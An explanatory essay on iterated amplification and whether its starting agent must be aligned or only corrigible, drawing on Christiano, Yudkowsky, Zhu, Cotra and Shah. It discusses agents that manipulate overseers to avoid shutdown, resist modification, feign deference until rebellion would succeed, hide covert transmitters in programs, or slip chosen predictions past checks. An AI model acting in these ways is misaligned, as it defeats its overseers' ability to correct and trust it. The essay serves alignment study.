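# Must iterated amplification start from an aligned agent, or only from a corrigible one?

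## How iterated amplification works and what it starts from

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training an AI system that is far more capable than any person and still tries to help its operators. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed it and worked on it at OpenAI. Developers would start with a weak system they have reason to trust and have many copies of it work together on tasks too hard for one copy. They would then train a new system to do alone what the group did, and repeat the process with that system. In a post for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei proposed using the method for tasks that people can neither carry out nor judge directly, and said they had so far explored it only in a preliminary way.

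LessWrong's reference page *Iterated Amplification* defines the method as first building weak aligned AIs and then using each one to build another that is slightly smarter and still aligned. "Aligned" means, roughly, trying to do what the operator wants. The dispute starts because this definition requires even the first, weak AIs to be aligned. If developers need an aligned AI before they can begin, the method may presuppose what it is supposed to produce. Christiano's answer relies on corrigibility, roughly a disposition to accept correction.

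### The trade-off behind the proposal

In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a guest post on Christiano's blog, Ajeya Cotra motivates the method with the example of a personal assistant. Developers could train the assistant by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. The reward could be based on how satisfied people are with the eventual results. Such an assistant might find strategies that no human would think of. But satisfaction is only a proxy for what people care about, and Cotra worries that the best way to maximise even an almost correct proxy could be disastrous.

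The cautious alternative is imitation learning, which trains a program to behave like an expert by using examples of the expert's behaviour. The program stays within the range of known human behaviour, which removes much of the danger (though not all of it, as Cotra notes) but also limits the program to roughly human ability.

Iterated amplification keeps the cautious training methods and is meant to gain the extra ability by organising agents to work together. Similarly, a chief executive with a large staff gets far more done in a day than they would alone, even if nobody on the staff is smarter than they are.

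### One round, with numbers

Call the starting agent A[0] and the agent after n rounds A[n]. Amplification combines many calls to A[n], usually by splitting a task into parts, so that the whole can do more than one call can. Distillation trains a new, faster agent to do what the amplified system does. One round is then

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(A[n])).

Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, includes the human, H, in the formula Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])) because H directs the amplified system in every round.

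Suppose a client asks what it will cost to send six people to Lisbon for three nights (the figures are invented). H splits the question into three parts and gives each to a copy of A[0], making four workers in all. One copy prices the flights at 6 × $400 = $2,400, another prices the rooms at 6 × 3 × $150 = $2,700, and the third prices the meals at 6 × 3 × $50 = $900. H adds these up and answers $6,000.

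The developers collect many such questions with the answers the four workers gave, and train A[1] to produce the answer in one call. They would typically use gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which measures the network's error on examples and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error.

Next the client asks which of three cities would be cheapest. H gives one city to each of three copies of A[1]. Each call now does the work of four workers, so the answer reflects the work of 1 + 3 × 4 = 13, though only H and three calls ran. If A[2] learns to do this in one call, the next amplified system does the work of 1 + 3 × 13 = 40. After ten rounds, a single call to A[10] would do the work of 88,573. That is an upper limit, since it assumes that distillation loses nothing, and more workers help only if the question can be split into parts.

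Distillation can use reward as well as imitation. Alex Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, calls it a common misconception that the scheme only copies, amplifies and copies again. In Zhu's account, imitation gets the new agent started, but most of the assurance that it is aligned comes from reward. The amplified system rates the new agent's behaviour and questions it about its reasons, while dedicated teams look for situations that would lead it to misbehave. How much this matters is disputed. A commenter on Cotra's post thought the method was safe if each new agent imitates the amplified system but unsafe if it maximises a reward from that system, and asked for separate names for the two designs.

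Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search procedure uses those suggestions to look ahead through many continuations and find better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected, and the next search uses the improved network. The loop ends when running the search no longer changes the network's suggestions.

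Amplification differs from AlphaGo in a way that matters for safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, observed that AlphaGo has a precise outside standard, while amplification as he understood it allows none. The rules of Go determine who won, however strange the moves, but no comparable rules determine whether an assistant has served its client well. Whatever keeps the system on the operator's side must therefore be present in the agents early on and survive every round.

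### Why the overseer should be stronger than the agent

The overseer is whoever judges and trains the agent. For the first agent this is the human, H, alone, and for each later one it is H helped by copies of the previous agent. H therefore stays involved throughout, with better helpers each round. One reader thought the human dropped out after the first round because Cotra wrote that the amplified system "takes over the role of H", but another reader corrected this.

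Each new agent should be stronger than its predecessor and weaker than the system that trained it. Zhu describes this as two steps forward, through amplification, and one step back, through distillation. In the Lisbon example, A[1] might answer $5,100 because it left out the meals. A[1] made one quick judgment, while its overseer can have three copies of A[0] work on the parts and find the missing $900. The same advantage should help the overseer recognise a plan that works against the operator.

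Thorough checks take a lot of resources, so the overseer makes them rarely and at random, and penalizes failure heavily. Zhu compares this to a tax audit with terrifying punishments. If the overseer audits one answer in a hundred, and an undetected deception earns one extra unit of reward, deception lowers the agent's expected reward once the penalty exceeds 99 units. This assumes that an audit always detects deception, and Zhu says everything depends on the overseer's ability to evaluate the agent's justifications extremely thoroughly. Zhu considers making an agent's reasoning intelligible enough for this a major open problem in the agenda.

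Christiano did not think a stronger overseer was necessary. In a comment under Yudkowsky's critique, he argued that even if amplification failed, developers could at least use an overseer only slightly less smart than the system in training. In the first training run, however, the overseer has no earlier agent to help, so the gap between overseer and agent is the gap between an unaided person and whatever that person is training.

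### An argument by induction

The argument that the method is safe has the form of a proof by induction, which establishes a statement for every whole number. Here the statement, S(n), is that agent A[n] is safe. The proof needs a first case, S(0), and a step showing that whenever S(n) holds, S(n+1) holds too. The step takes us from S(0) to S(1), from S(1) to S(2), and so on. If S(0) is false, the proof doesn't show that any later agent is safe, even if the step is valid.

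Each round of iterated amplification has two steps: amplification must turn a safe agent into a safe group, and distillation must turn that group into a safe new agent. Cotra lists both as necessary, along with the condition that some people can keep improving without limit by delegating, but doubts that the three conditions are sufficient. Nobody in this debate claims to have proved any of this. Replying to Yudkowsky, Christiano described a goal with the same structure, which is to build weak agents that are not "internally doing problematic optimization", combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimisation, and repeat the process.

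The question of whether the method must start from an aligned agent or only a corrigible one is about S(0), the starting agent. But the amplification step can also go wrong, even when all the agents mean well. Zhu gives the example of an operator who wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views as a subgoal. Another group, which doesn't know what the subgoal is for, competently pursues it by counting every view three times. Zhu also mentions that odd inputs, such as a weirdly compelling argument, could make a group of aligned agents "go insane".

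One of Christiano's remedies for the step, which he calls reliability amplification, combines agents that are right only some of the time into a group that is right almost always. If each agent is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 90 per cent of the time and a vote of five about 94 per cent, provided that their errors are independent. Voting does not remove a flaw that all the agents share, and copies of one starting agent may well share its flaws.

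The inductive step restricts which agents can serve as the base case, because S must describe a property that the starting agent has and that can survive the later rounds. Instructions passed down a long chain of well-meaning delegates tend to become distorted. If each handover kept 99 per cent of the meaning, about 37 per cent would be left after a hundred handovers. Zhu gives this kind of drift as the reason Christiano wants the induction to preserve corrigibility from round to round.

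### What the process could start from

The sources do not agree on what A[0] is, and some of the quarrel over the first case comes from that.

The simplest candidate is the human. Zhu describes an idealised version in which a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. This amounts to an endless tree of Hughs, each splitting a question and passing the parts down. It shows what amplification could reach if copying were perfect and required no resources. Zhu warns against confusing it with the actual process, in which each node in the tree would be an artificial assistant.

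Another candidate is a learned imitation of a human, which is the version Yudkowsky mostly attacks. He describes copies that each work for at most a day, because training needs many examples and nobody could collect enough of them if each took a person a month. Cotra also assumes that A[0] can acquire "nearly human-level capabilities" by imitation, which she says would take much more powerful imitation than existing systems could manage. A reader commented under her post that this wording was misleading, and reported that Christiano had said in another discussion that he would probably correct it. Yudkowsky understood the realistic version to start with agents less intelligent than an average person.

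Zhu's FAQ proposes a restricted question-answering system. It would build a detailed model of the world from a large body of text, such as Wikipedia. Developers would then limit it, for instance by giving it little time to think about each answer. These limits should keep it too weak to do anything dangerous without its overseer recognising the danger, while the developers train it to be corrigible. The system would not resemble a person, and Zhu accepts that it would get many details of human values wrong.

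Finally, the process could start from an untrained network guided by a human. Cotra's outline of the algorithm begins with "random initialization", a network whose internal numbers are set by chance and whose answers are noise. Readers objected that amplifying noise is pointless. One of them explained that in the first round H ignores the useless helper and does the task alone, so Amplify(H, A[0]) is simply H, and A[1] is Distill(H), an agent trained on the work of one unaided person. Another reader calculated that if A[0] is useless and H consults two copies of the current agent in each round, A[n] stands in for 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is zero at the start, one after the first round and 1,023 after ten.

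The human, the imitation and the untrained network are therefore similar starting points, because in each case the first learned agent with any ability is Distill(H), whether it is labelled A[0] or A[1]. An untrained network makes S(0) easy, since its random outputs follow no plan, but it moves the difficulty to the first distillation, where learning from human examples or judgements must produce a capable agent that isn't harmful. The restricted question-answerer is different because it gets its ability from a large body of text, and the human's task is to shape and limit that ability.

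### How the debate unfolded

Christiano developed the proposal in blog posts in 2016 and 2017. LessWrong republished many of them between November 2018 and February 2019, so their dates there are later than those of criticisms written after the original posts. A link to Cotra's summary was posted on LessWrong on 5 March 2018. Three days later, Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) offered money for good objections to his approach. The largest award listed in the results, $5,000, went to Wei Dai, a regular participant in these discussions, for a post and related discussion that included points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces.

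Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote his critique on 16 March and published it on 19 May with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. He said he was criticising his own understanding of the proposal, which might be mistaken. Zhu's FAQ followed on 1 July, after long conversations with Christiano. Christiano had asked for corrections to serious errors in earlier drafts, and he endorsed the final text as a reasonable representation of his views. Yudkowsky restated his objection in the comments, this time making the starting agent a main part of it, and Christiano replied.

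## What being aligned or corrigible would require of the starting agent

Christiano has used three words for the property that the first agent needs and that every later round must preserve. He first used "benign", wrote in June 2017 that he should have been arguing for "corrigible", and published a definition of "aligned" in April 2018. The words overlap in meaning, and other researchers use some of them differently, so readers can easily misjudge how much the proposal requires of its starting agent.

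### Aligned and benign

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns only motives, so an assistant that misunderstands an instruction or fails to foresee a side effect can still be aligned. Teaching it more about H makes it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same definition.

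Christiano counts an agent as aligned if it is trying to do what H wants, even if it is wrong about what that is. In his example, an agent buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. The agent is aligned on the *de dicto* reading of "what H wants", which requires only that it try to get whatever H wants. On the *de re* reading, it would have to be trying to get oranges. So a starting agent can be aligned while knowing little about human values, as long as it acts on its beliefs about what H wants in order to do what H wants.

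An aligned agent also tries to ask questions only when H would want it to. It weighs how much the decision matters to H, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be. Suppose a travel assistant is 70 per cent sure that H wants the morning flight, the wrong flight would cost H $300, and an interruption is as bad for H as losing $5. Guessing would cost H 0.3 × $300 = $90 on average, so the assistant should ask. If it were equally sure about a $10 meal, guessing would cost $3 on average, so it should order without asking. The assistant can get any of these estimates wrong and still be aligned.

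This tolerance of error creates a problem for the induction. Christiano lists building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one among the mistakes an aligned AI could make. So an aligned A[n] could make an honest mistake while helping to train its successor that leaves A[n+1] unaligned.

Christiano also calls the definition "extremely imprecise". Nobody knows quite what "trying" means for a machine-learning system. He warns against equating a system's motives with its training objective, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and humans don't generally aim at it. If an assistant is too weak to recognise H or communicate with H, it may be meaningless to ask whose side it is on.

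Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the older term "benign" for an agent that "optimizes in accordance with our preferences". Read literally, this is a condition on any search for outcomes the agent carries out. A network that outputs noise does no such search, so it meets the condition trivially, even though it isn't trying to help anyone. The condition is harder to apply to an agent that does search, because Christiano allows a benign agent to be mistaken about our preferences but gives no rule for how mistaken it can be before its optimisation no longer accords with them.

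### Corrigible in 2015 and in 2017

Yudkowsky introduced the idea of corrigibility, and Robert Miles, another AI safety writer, suggested the name. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what it requires of an agent. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

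They expected most agents to fail these conditions by default. An agent that maximises a utility function U (a numerical score for outcomes) will usually achieve more U if it keeps maximising U. It therefore has a reason to resist modification, even if it fully understands that its programmers meant to give it a different function.

They studied this using a single form of correction, a shutdown button. The simplest design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose (the figures are invented) that normal work is worth 10 units, that H will press the button with probability 0.5, and that the agent can give up 1 unit of work to talk H out of it, lowering the probability to 0.1. If the reward for shutting down is 2, the agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 from leaving H alone and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 from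 manipulating H.

Raising the reward to 30 reverses the incentive. The agent now expects 20 if it leaves H alone, but if it spends 1 unit on frightening H into pressing the button, raising the probability of a press to 0.9, it expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.9. A reward of 10 removes both incentives to manipulate H, because the agent then gets the same whether or not H presses. The fewer units manipulation takes, the closer to 10 the reward has to be. Even at exactly 10, the agent has no reason to spend anything on repairing a broken button. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

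They also did not think that developers could simply add penalties for deception. A penalised agent would still have a reason to deceive, and would look for ways to influence its programmers that fall outside the definition of "deception". They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent that never searches for a way round its programmers, even when the search is sure to fail.

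Christiano's *Corrigibility* uses the word "in the broadest possible sense". A corrigible agent in this sense helps people find out whether they built the right AI and fix it if they didn't. It keeps them informed and helps them clarify their preferences, make better decisions, and acquire resources and keep control of them. It also makes sure that their AI systems keep doing all this. The 2015 conditions mostly require an agent to leave correction possible, while much of Christiano's list requires active help. A pocket calculator, for example, doesn't resist being switched off, but it doesn't help its owners find out whether they bought the right one.

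The narrower property is still worth having. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally defined a variant called shutdown instructability and showed that it ensures appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy, and keeps the agent from harming its user.

### Why an act-based agent turns off

Christiano proposes to get corrigibility in the broad sense by building act-based agents, which serve their overseer's short-term preferences about what they do next. His Arbital essay *Act-based agents* describes a few designs. An approval-directed agent takes the action the user would most approve of. An imitation learner does what the user would tell it to do. A narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer it to take.

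Preferences can be more or less short-term. Christiano gives the example of a machine choosing a chess move for a user who may have preferences about castling now, keeping the bishop, winning the game, and living a fulfilling life, to which winning might contribute. An act-based agent serves preferences nearer the short-term end, such as the one about castling. Christiano admits he can't say exactly which difference between short-term and long-term preferences matters.

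An approval-directed agent predicts, for each action it might take, how H would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" It then takes the action with the best predicted answer. Suppose H presses the off button while the agent is halfway through booking the trip to Lisbon. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agent predicts a 5 for stopping, a 2 for finishing the booking first and a 1 for disabling the button, so it stops.

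Christiano writes that this kind of corrigibility "doesn't require any special machinery", because nobody had to balance the value of shutting down against the value of the booking. The argument that agents protect their goals doesn't apply in its usual form, because H has preferences about whether the agent resists modification. An agent that predicts H's reactions will score resistance low, as it would any other act H dislikes.

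A rough model of H is enough for this. If every prediction above could be wrong by a full point, stopping would still score at least 4 and finishing the booking at most 3. The same error would often make the agent pick the worse of two hotels that H would rate 4.2 and 4.0, but H would only end up in a slightly worse room. Christiano thinks the important judgements are generally easy, like the first one, since even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that users don't approve of an agent that kills them. He also argues that it is easier to judge whether a described plan misleads somebody than to invent a misleading plan, so an agent clever enough to deceive H should be clever enough to predict H's objection.

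Christiano contrasts this with an agent that shares H's long-term values and accepts correction only because correction serves those values. If its values differ slightly from H's, correction will in some situations no longer serve them, and the agent and H will then become adversaries.

Yudkowsky did not accept that a rough model was safe. In a comment on the Arbital essay, Christiano describes Yudkowsky's objection that a system trained to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, using a notion of utility it has learned slightly wrong. The system might then kill its users because that scores highest. Christiano was "not impressed" and replied that this would be an objectively terrible prediction of what people approve of, and that the only question was how hard it would be for the system to notice this.

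Ryan Carey, who later co-wrote *Human Control*, raised a different difficulty in the same comments, and it seems to me harder to answer by appealing to common sense.

The essay's argument works for an agent that picks from the actions people ordinarily take, but an optimiser searches for the actions that score highest. Suppose the model badly overrates one action in a million. An agent choosing among ordinary actions will almost never encounter one, but an agent that compares ten million actions will encounter about ten and prefer them because they score highest. Christiano partly concedes this in *Corrigibility*. He writes that his argument mostly covers situations like those in training, and he hopes that adversarial training, which deliberately searches for inputs that cause failures, will handle the rest.

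"Preferences" is also ambiguous. Christiano later explained that he meant preferences on reflection, which are what H would want the agent to do next if H had a long time to think about it. He needs this reading because H often can't tell who is in control, so we can't rely on H's immediate judgment to determine whether H is in control. But under this reading, H's instruction can conflict with H's reflective preference. An agent that was very sure it knew what a more thoughtful H would want might decide that H was wrong to press the button. It will stop reliably only if it also predicts that H, on reflection, wants the button to work even when H presses it by mistake.

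Act-based agents are limited by their users' foresight. Christiano thinks the user can take days to evaluate a decision that the agent makes in seconds, and can use other act-based agents as helpers. The first agent's user has no such helpers, so an unaided person has to be able to judge that agent's actions.

### From benignity to corrigibility

Christiano's earlier posts treated "benign" as a property that an agent either has or lacks and that each round preserves. But slight errors about the overseer's preferences can accumulate over many rounds, and it is unclear at which round the agent stops being benign.

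Small errors matter less if the agent only has to be corrigible. An agent that has misunderstood H's taste in hotels, but wants H to find and fix its misunderstandings, still satisfies S(n). It stops satisfying S(n) only if an error is large enough to make it stop wanting correction, and Christiano could treat such an error as a discrete event. This is why he wrote that he should have been arguing for "corrigibility rather than benignity". He called the revised argument "still not quite right and not at all formal", and it depends on corrigible agents correcting errors faster than new rounds introduce them.

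*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes corrigibility as "alignment + extreme caution about whether it's aligned and cautious enough". In practice, the agent asks when it is unsure what its overseer would approve of. The overseer's assistants answer if they are confident, and otherwise refer the question to the human. For example, if an agent far down a chain of delegation is told to find a cheap flight and doesn't know whether one at three in the morning is acceptable, it sends the question back up the chain.

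On this description, a corrigible starting agent is already aligned in Christiano's sense, because it is trying to do what H wants. Corrigibility demands more than that, since the agent must also doubt that it has succeeded. But many people use "aligned" for an agent that has the right values. Corrigibility demands much less than this, since the agent can be wrong about a great deal, so calling an agent "only" corrigible makes sense when "aligned" is used this way.

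The narrower 2015 sense of corrigibility does separate it from alignment. An agent could pursue a badly chosen goal and never try to help, yet still allow shutdown because it is indifferent to its shutdown button. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in an interview with Wiblin, arguing for an AI that has no values of its own and defers entirely to its operators. Such a system could still count as aligned under Christiano's definition, because it would be trying to do what its operators want.

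### Four agents to test the definitions

Suppose four agents book travel for H. H tells each agent to cancel a booking and to let a technician change how the agent works.

| Agent | Aligned? | Corrigible? | Could it be the starting agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn: has nearly H's values and defends them | No | No | Only if its values were exactly right |
| Asking: has a rough idea of H's wishes, asks and defers | Yes | Yes, in the broad sense | Yes, if it is able enough and never stops deferring |
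| Feeble: harmless because it can do very little | The question barely applies | It can be switched off, and no more | Only as a placeholder |
| Waiting: defers until it can win | No | No | No |

The stubborn agent books trips that H would love 99 times out of 100. It refuses to let the technician change it because, by its own standards, the change would make it worse at booking such trips. Its values are close to H's, but it pursues its own copy of them rather than whatever H wants, so it fails Christiano's definition of alignment. As a starting agent, it would also pass on its one mistake, because it would want its successors to share its current values.

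The asking agent would often choose worse trips, because it doesn't know that H hates stopovers. But it cancels when H tells it to, explains what it had planned, and helps the technician find the fault. Asking questions would not be enough for it to count as corrigible, since an agent can consult people about a detail and never let them change its aim. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* parodies such an AI, which asks people for their favourite colour, hears that it is red, kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips.

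The feeble agent cancels because it is a script with an off switch. Soares and colleagues point out that simple agents are easy to shut down, and that problems arise only when an agent can consider disabling the button or manipulating the programmers. The feeble agent's obedience is therefore no evidence about what a more capable version would do. Some versions of iterated amplification begin with an untrained network, which is a feeble agent that serves as a placeholder while the human does the work. The FAQ proposes a restricted question-answerer, which is meant to be an asking agent that happens to be too limited to do harm.

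The waiting agent behaves exactly like the asking agent. It cancels, explains and helps, because it calculates that rebellion would fail. Suppose it values success at 100 units, failure at −50 and continued obedience at 0. If p is the probability that rebellion succeeds, rebellion has the higher expected value when 100p > 50(1 − p), or p > 1/3. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the change of behaviour at that point a treacherous turn. The waiting agent is the worst possible start, since every round of amplification adds ability and may raise p. While it is weak, H can't use instructions to distinguish it from the asking agent, so neither alignment nor corrigibility can be defined by behaviour alone.

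Nate Soares once listed reasons a weak young AI might accept a correction: it might be corrigible, it might be pursuing goodness without being corrigible, or it might be pursuing some other goal and calculate that obeying is safer than risking shutdown. So even an agent that isn't corrigible may let a technician change it while it is weak, if resisting would set back its goals more than the change would.

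### What Yudkowsky and Christiano each mean by the word

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used to distinguish two concepts. He associated the first with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and took it to be a constraint that designers impose from outside on an agent with some goal, so that they can, for example, shut it down. He associated the second with Christiano and took it to be about building an agent that behaves well in the first place, by learning what its user prefers and accepting corrections.

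In a conversation with Yudkowsky published in 2022, Shah said he saw corrigibility as a way to specify how an AI should learn which outcomes to aim for, so that nobody has to specify the outcomes directly. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant the word that way. He meant motivations that stop a system from wanting to kill you after you failed to build it exactly right, and after looking at Christiano's post, he thought Christiano was using the word in roughly the same way. Shah then concluded that everyone had been talking about the same behaviours, and that the shutdown button was a test of whether those behaviours could fit an agent that maximises expected utility. The 2015 paper supports him. It describes the ideal as a system that somehow understands that it may be flawed, which is close to the FAQ's "extreme caution", and it turns to the button for lack of a way to formalise that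 understanding.

Shah still saw a difference in what people wanted corrigibility for. Yudkowsky wants it as protection after a failure, whereas Shah had thought of it more as a way for an AI to find out, over time, what is good. The difference matters for act-based agents because their willingness to shut down comes from the same learned motivation as everything else they do. If training instils the wrong motivation, it may also remove that willingness, leaving no separate mechanism to catch the mistake. Christiano grants that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against failures of the learning itself.

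They also disagree about whether people must understand corrigibility before relying on it. Both suspect that it has a simple core. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky would not trust it unless that core were simple enough for people to formalise and check, because an AI that seemed corrigible below human level might behave in extreme ways once it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle. Christiano hopes that the agent will pick up corrigible habits of reasoning from humans who supervise the individual steps, and he doesn't expect it to hold corrigibility as a principle that it could reconsider. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and use to analyse AI systems.

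The largest remaining disagreement is about what happens when an agent trained on safe tasks faces dangerous ones. Yudkowsky told Shah he expected the agent's skill at achieving goals to carry over and its corrigibility to fail. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either outcome. He later wrote that he still thought Yudkowsky and Christiano had different things in mind, but that the real disagreement might be about how hard it is to get corrigibility.

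## The objection that the first step needs an agent that is already safe

Yudkowsky argued twice in 2018 that developers could not get a suitable starting agent without first solving the problem they want iterated amplification to solve. In May he treated the starting agent as an imitation of a person and asked how exact the imitation had to be. In July he treated it as a corrigible agent quite unlike a person and asked how intelligent it had to be.

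Yudkowsky didn't present the May argument as a proof. In the critique that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published, he complains that the proposal has many free variables. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano would sometimes give an answer that dealt with it but seemed to make other difficulties worse. Yudkowsky couldn't find a set of choices under which everything worked at once.

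### The argument from imitation

With its premises numbered, the May argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as that person.
2. Imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them, so only an extremely capable AI could learn to do it.
3. An AI that capable is dangerous unless somebody has already aligned it.
4. A less capable AI could learn a cruder imitation, but nobody knows how crude an imitation can be before it stops being trustworthy.
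5. Developers who can trust a very capable AI to imitate people faithfully have already solved the problem of aligning a very capable AI.

Conclusion: developers need an aligned and very capable AI before they can begin, so amplification can't be how they get their first one.

The conclusion follows only if no imitation is both crude enough for a harmless AI to learn and exact enough to trust. Yudkowsky worried that this was the case but didn't claim to have shown it.

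### X and only X

Exact imitation appealed to Yudkowsky because it would avoid a problem he calls "X-and-only-X". Suppose developers train an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run the program on a thousand scrambled cubes, count its moves, and reward the AI for short solutions. This measures X, which here means solving cubes.

Now suppose the program also does Y, which is switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals. It could pass messages out of a machine that has no network connection, while still solving every cube in the same number of moves and earning the same reward. The developers wanted a program that the AI had optimised only for solving cubes. They can't write a simple formula that scores this, because they would have to list every harmful thing a program might do on the side.

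A careless team can reward X and let the training run, but a careful team has to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that difficulties of this kind would together add two years to a careful team's work.

Christiano described the problem a little differently. In his account, optimising an agent only for X in training can produce one that itself optimises for Y, so its actions serve both. The danger then comes from a search inside the agent, which is the harmful optimisation he wants to keep out of every round.

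An exact imitation of H would not add a hidden Y that H would leave out. If H would write a cube solver without a transmitter in it, so would an exact copy of H. Yudkowsky named Christiano and Carl Shulman as two people he considered reasonably aligned. He was "pretty much okay" with somebody giving them the keys to the universe, since he expected to get the keys back. He would not have said this of a reinforcement learner that maximised either man's approval.

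### Why an exact imitator would be powerful

Yudkowsky supports the second premise with examples. It is easier to build a program that beats Shuusaku, a celebrated historical Go player, than one whose games a scholar couldn't distinguish from Shuusaku's own. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because an imitator needs all of the calculator's abilities as well as its own. By this reasoning, an AI that a judge could never tell apart from a human, however long they talked, would probably be smarter than anyone on Earth.

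Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. Since nobody in this exchange defends an exact imitation as the starting agent, the May argument depends mostly on what happens when the imitation is inexact.

The examples also don't show that whatever does the learning has to be intelligent, and the extra intelligence is necessary only if it does. They involve an intelligent being that studies another and works out what it would do. But a photocopier reproduces a letter exactly without understanding it, and natural selection produced human intelligence without having any. If gradient descent happened to find a network that computed exactly what H's brain computes, the network would have H's abilities and no others.

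Yudkowsky thinks the first step needs an agent that is already safe, and said so more clearly in July. He accepts that gradient descent has no aims of its own. But he thinks anything able to reproduce humanlike thinking accurately from labelled examples would have to be so powerful that developers could no longer assume the same of it. If he is wrong, and a mindless training process can copy a person well enough, the exact imitation is no more dangerous than the person.

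Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an intelligent imitator could be dangerous even though its only job is to predict. Predicting a person well sometimes involves choosing what to attend to and think about. Those choices have to serve a goal, presumably accurate prediction, and an agent can achieve most goals better if it first gains control over people and resources. A predictor of H could, for instance, make H's behaviour more predictable by locking H in a room.

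The weak point is the step from predicting to controlling. A system that looks only for the best answer to the current question, given a fixed set of records, gains nothing by locking anybody up, but one that aims for accuracy over the coming years might gain a lot. Both would score equally well on the records, so the developers couldn't tell from the score which one they had trained.

If the imitator is as powerful as Yudkowsky thinks, developers face two difficulties. First, somebody might be able to build a dangerous AI well before anybody could build an exact imitator. Second, the imitator is the least capable AI from which this version of amplification can start, so amplification can't have produced it. Its developers would be trying to use an unaligned superintelligence to carry out their plan for alignment.

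The people training the agent would have to isolate it very strictly. They couldn't even let it choose which questions to ask people when learning about them, because it could use the questions for its own ends. It would have to learn from whatever examples they gave it, which adds to the worry about how many examples the method needs.

### How inexact the imitation could be

Yudkowsky's answer depends on how the imitation differs from the original, and he considers several ways of measuring the difference.

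Developers might measure how closely the imitation's output matches H's. But even if its emails match H's in 999 of every 1,000 characters, something intelligent that chooses the remaining character can change one digit of a bank account number and send the client's money for the Lisbon trip to somebody else. Yudkowsky expected the X-and-only-X guarantee to fail very quickly with this sort of closeness.

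Yudkowsky thought that an imitation of Christiano would be much safer if its only difference from him were that it was five IQ points duller, and if the developers knew this for certain. He thought that a slightly duller Christiano would not start hiding transmitters in cube solvers.

The developers might instead accept any imitation that people can't distinguish from a human. Yudkowsky thought this standard would remove the guarantee entirely, because it rules out only the harms that people can detect. A human inspector who can't find the transmitter in the program also won't notice that the imitation has become the kind of agent that puts one there.

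The harm from errors therefore depends on whether anything is choosing them. An assistant who carelessly gets one digit in a thousand wrong will mostly cause payments to fail, but a thief with the same error rate will choose errors that make him rich. Training usually gives developers only an error rate, which can't distinguish the two. Christiano's reply depends on training imitations that make only careless mistakes.

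Yudkowsky also feared that developers would have to lower the standard of imitation so far that the thing they imitated was no longer very intelligent, human, or known to be aligned. He thought it would be very demanding even to copy a person with an IQ of 90 who thinks for one day, if the copy had to remain sensible and well-meaning as one part of an enormous bureaucracy of copies. He thought that any AI able to do this could think about whole systems roughly as such people do, and could therefore hide things from its developers. After the first round, its task would be even harder because it would have to imitate the whole bureaucracy.

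### A million predictors checking one another

Christiano once suggested a way to get faithful imitation from untrusted AIs. As Yudkowsky understood it, developers would train a million smart predictors, varied enough that at least one would have the sole goal of predicting faithfully. When the predictions diverged, the developers would ask a real person what they would do, then discard the predictors that had got it wrong.

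The scheme is meant to guard against agents like the waiting agent, which behaves well until it can win. A dishonest predictor might be accurate for years and then deliberately make one bad prediction at a critical moment, but that prediction would differ from the honest predictor's. The developers could then pause, ask the person, and discard the dishonest predictor before anyone acted on its prediction.

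The obvious problem is that with a million predictors in place of one, an hour-long computation takes about 114 years on the same hardware. Yudkowsky thought a project could remain viable if it were about 20 times slower than its competitors, but not a million times slower. Christiano was stricter, and called even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed".

The checking also takes a lot of work. In a rough calculation on MIRI's site, which he said might be wrong, Yudkowsky imagines an amplified system whose members send one another a quadrillion messages, and supposes that an attacker could corrupt the result by tampering with a billion of them. A dishonest predictor gives each of those billion messages a one-in-a-million chance of being replaced with one it has chosen, so it replaces about a thousand on average.

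The probabilities a predictor assigns have to add up to one. To put one millionth on a false message, the dishonest predictor has to take that millionth away from the messages a person might really send. So whenever the developers check a prediction against a real person, the dishonest predictor has given that person's actual message 0.999999 times the probability an honest predictor gave it. After n checks, its credibility compared with an honest predictor's has fallen to

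0.999999ⁿ.

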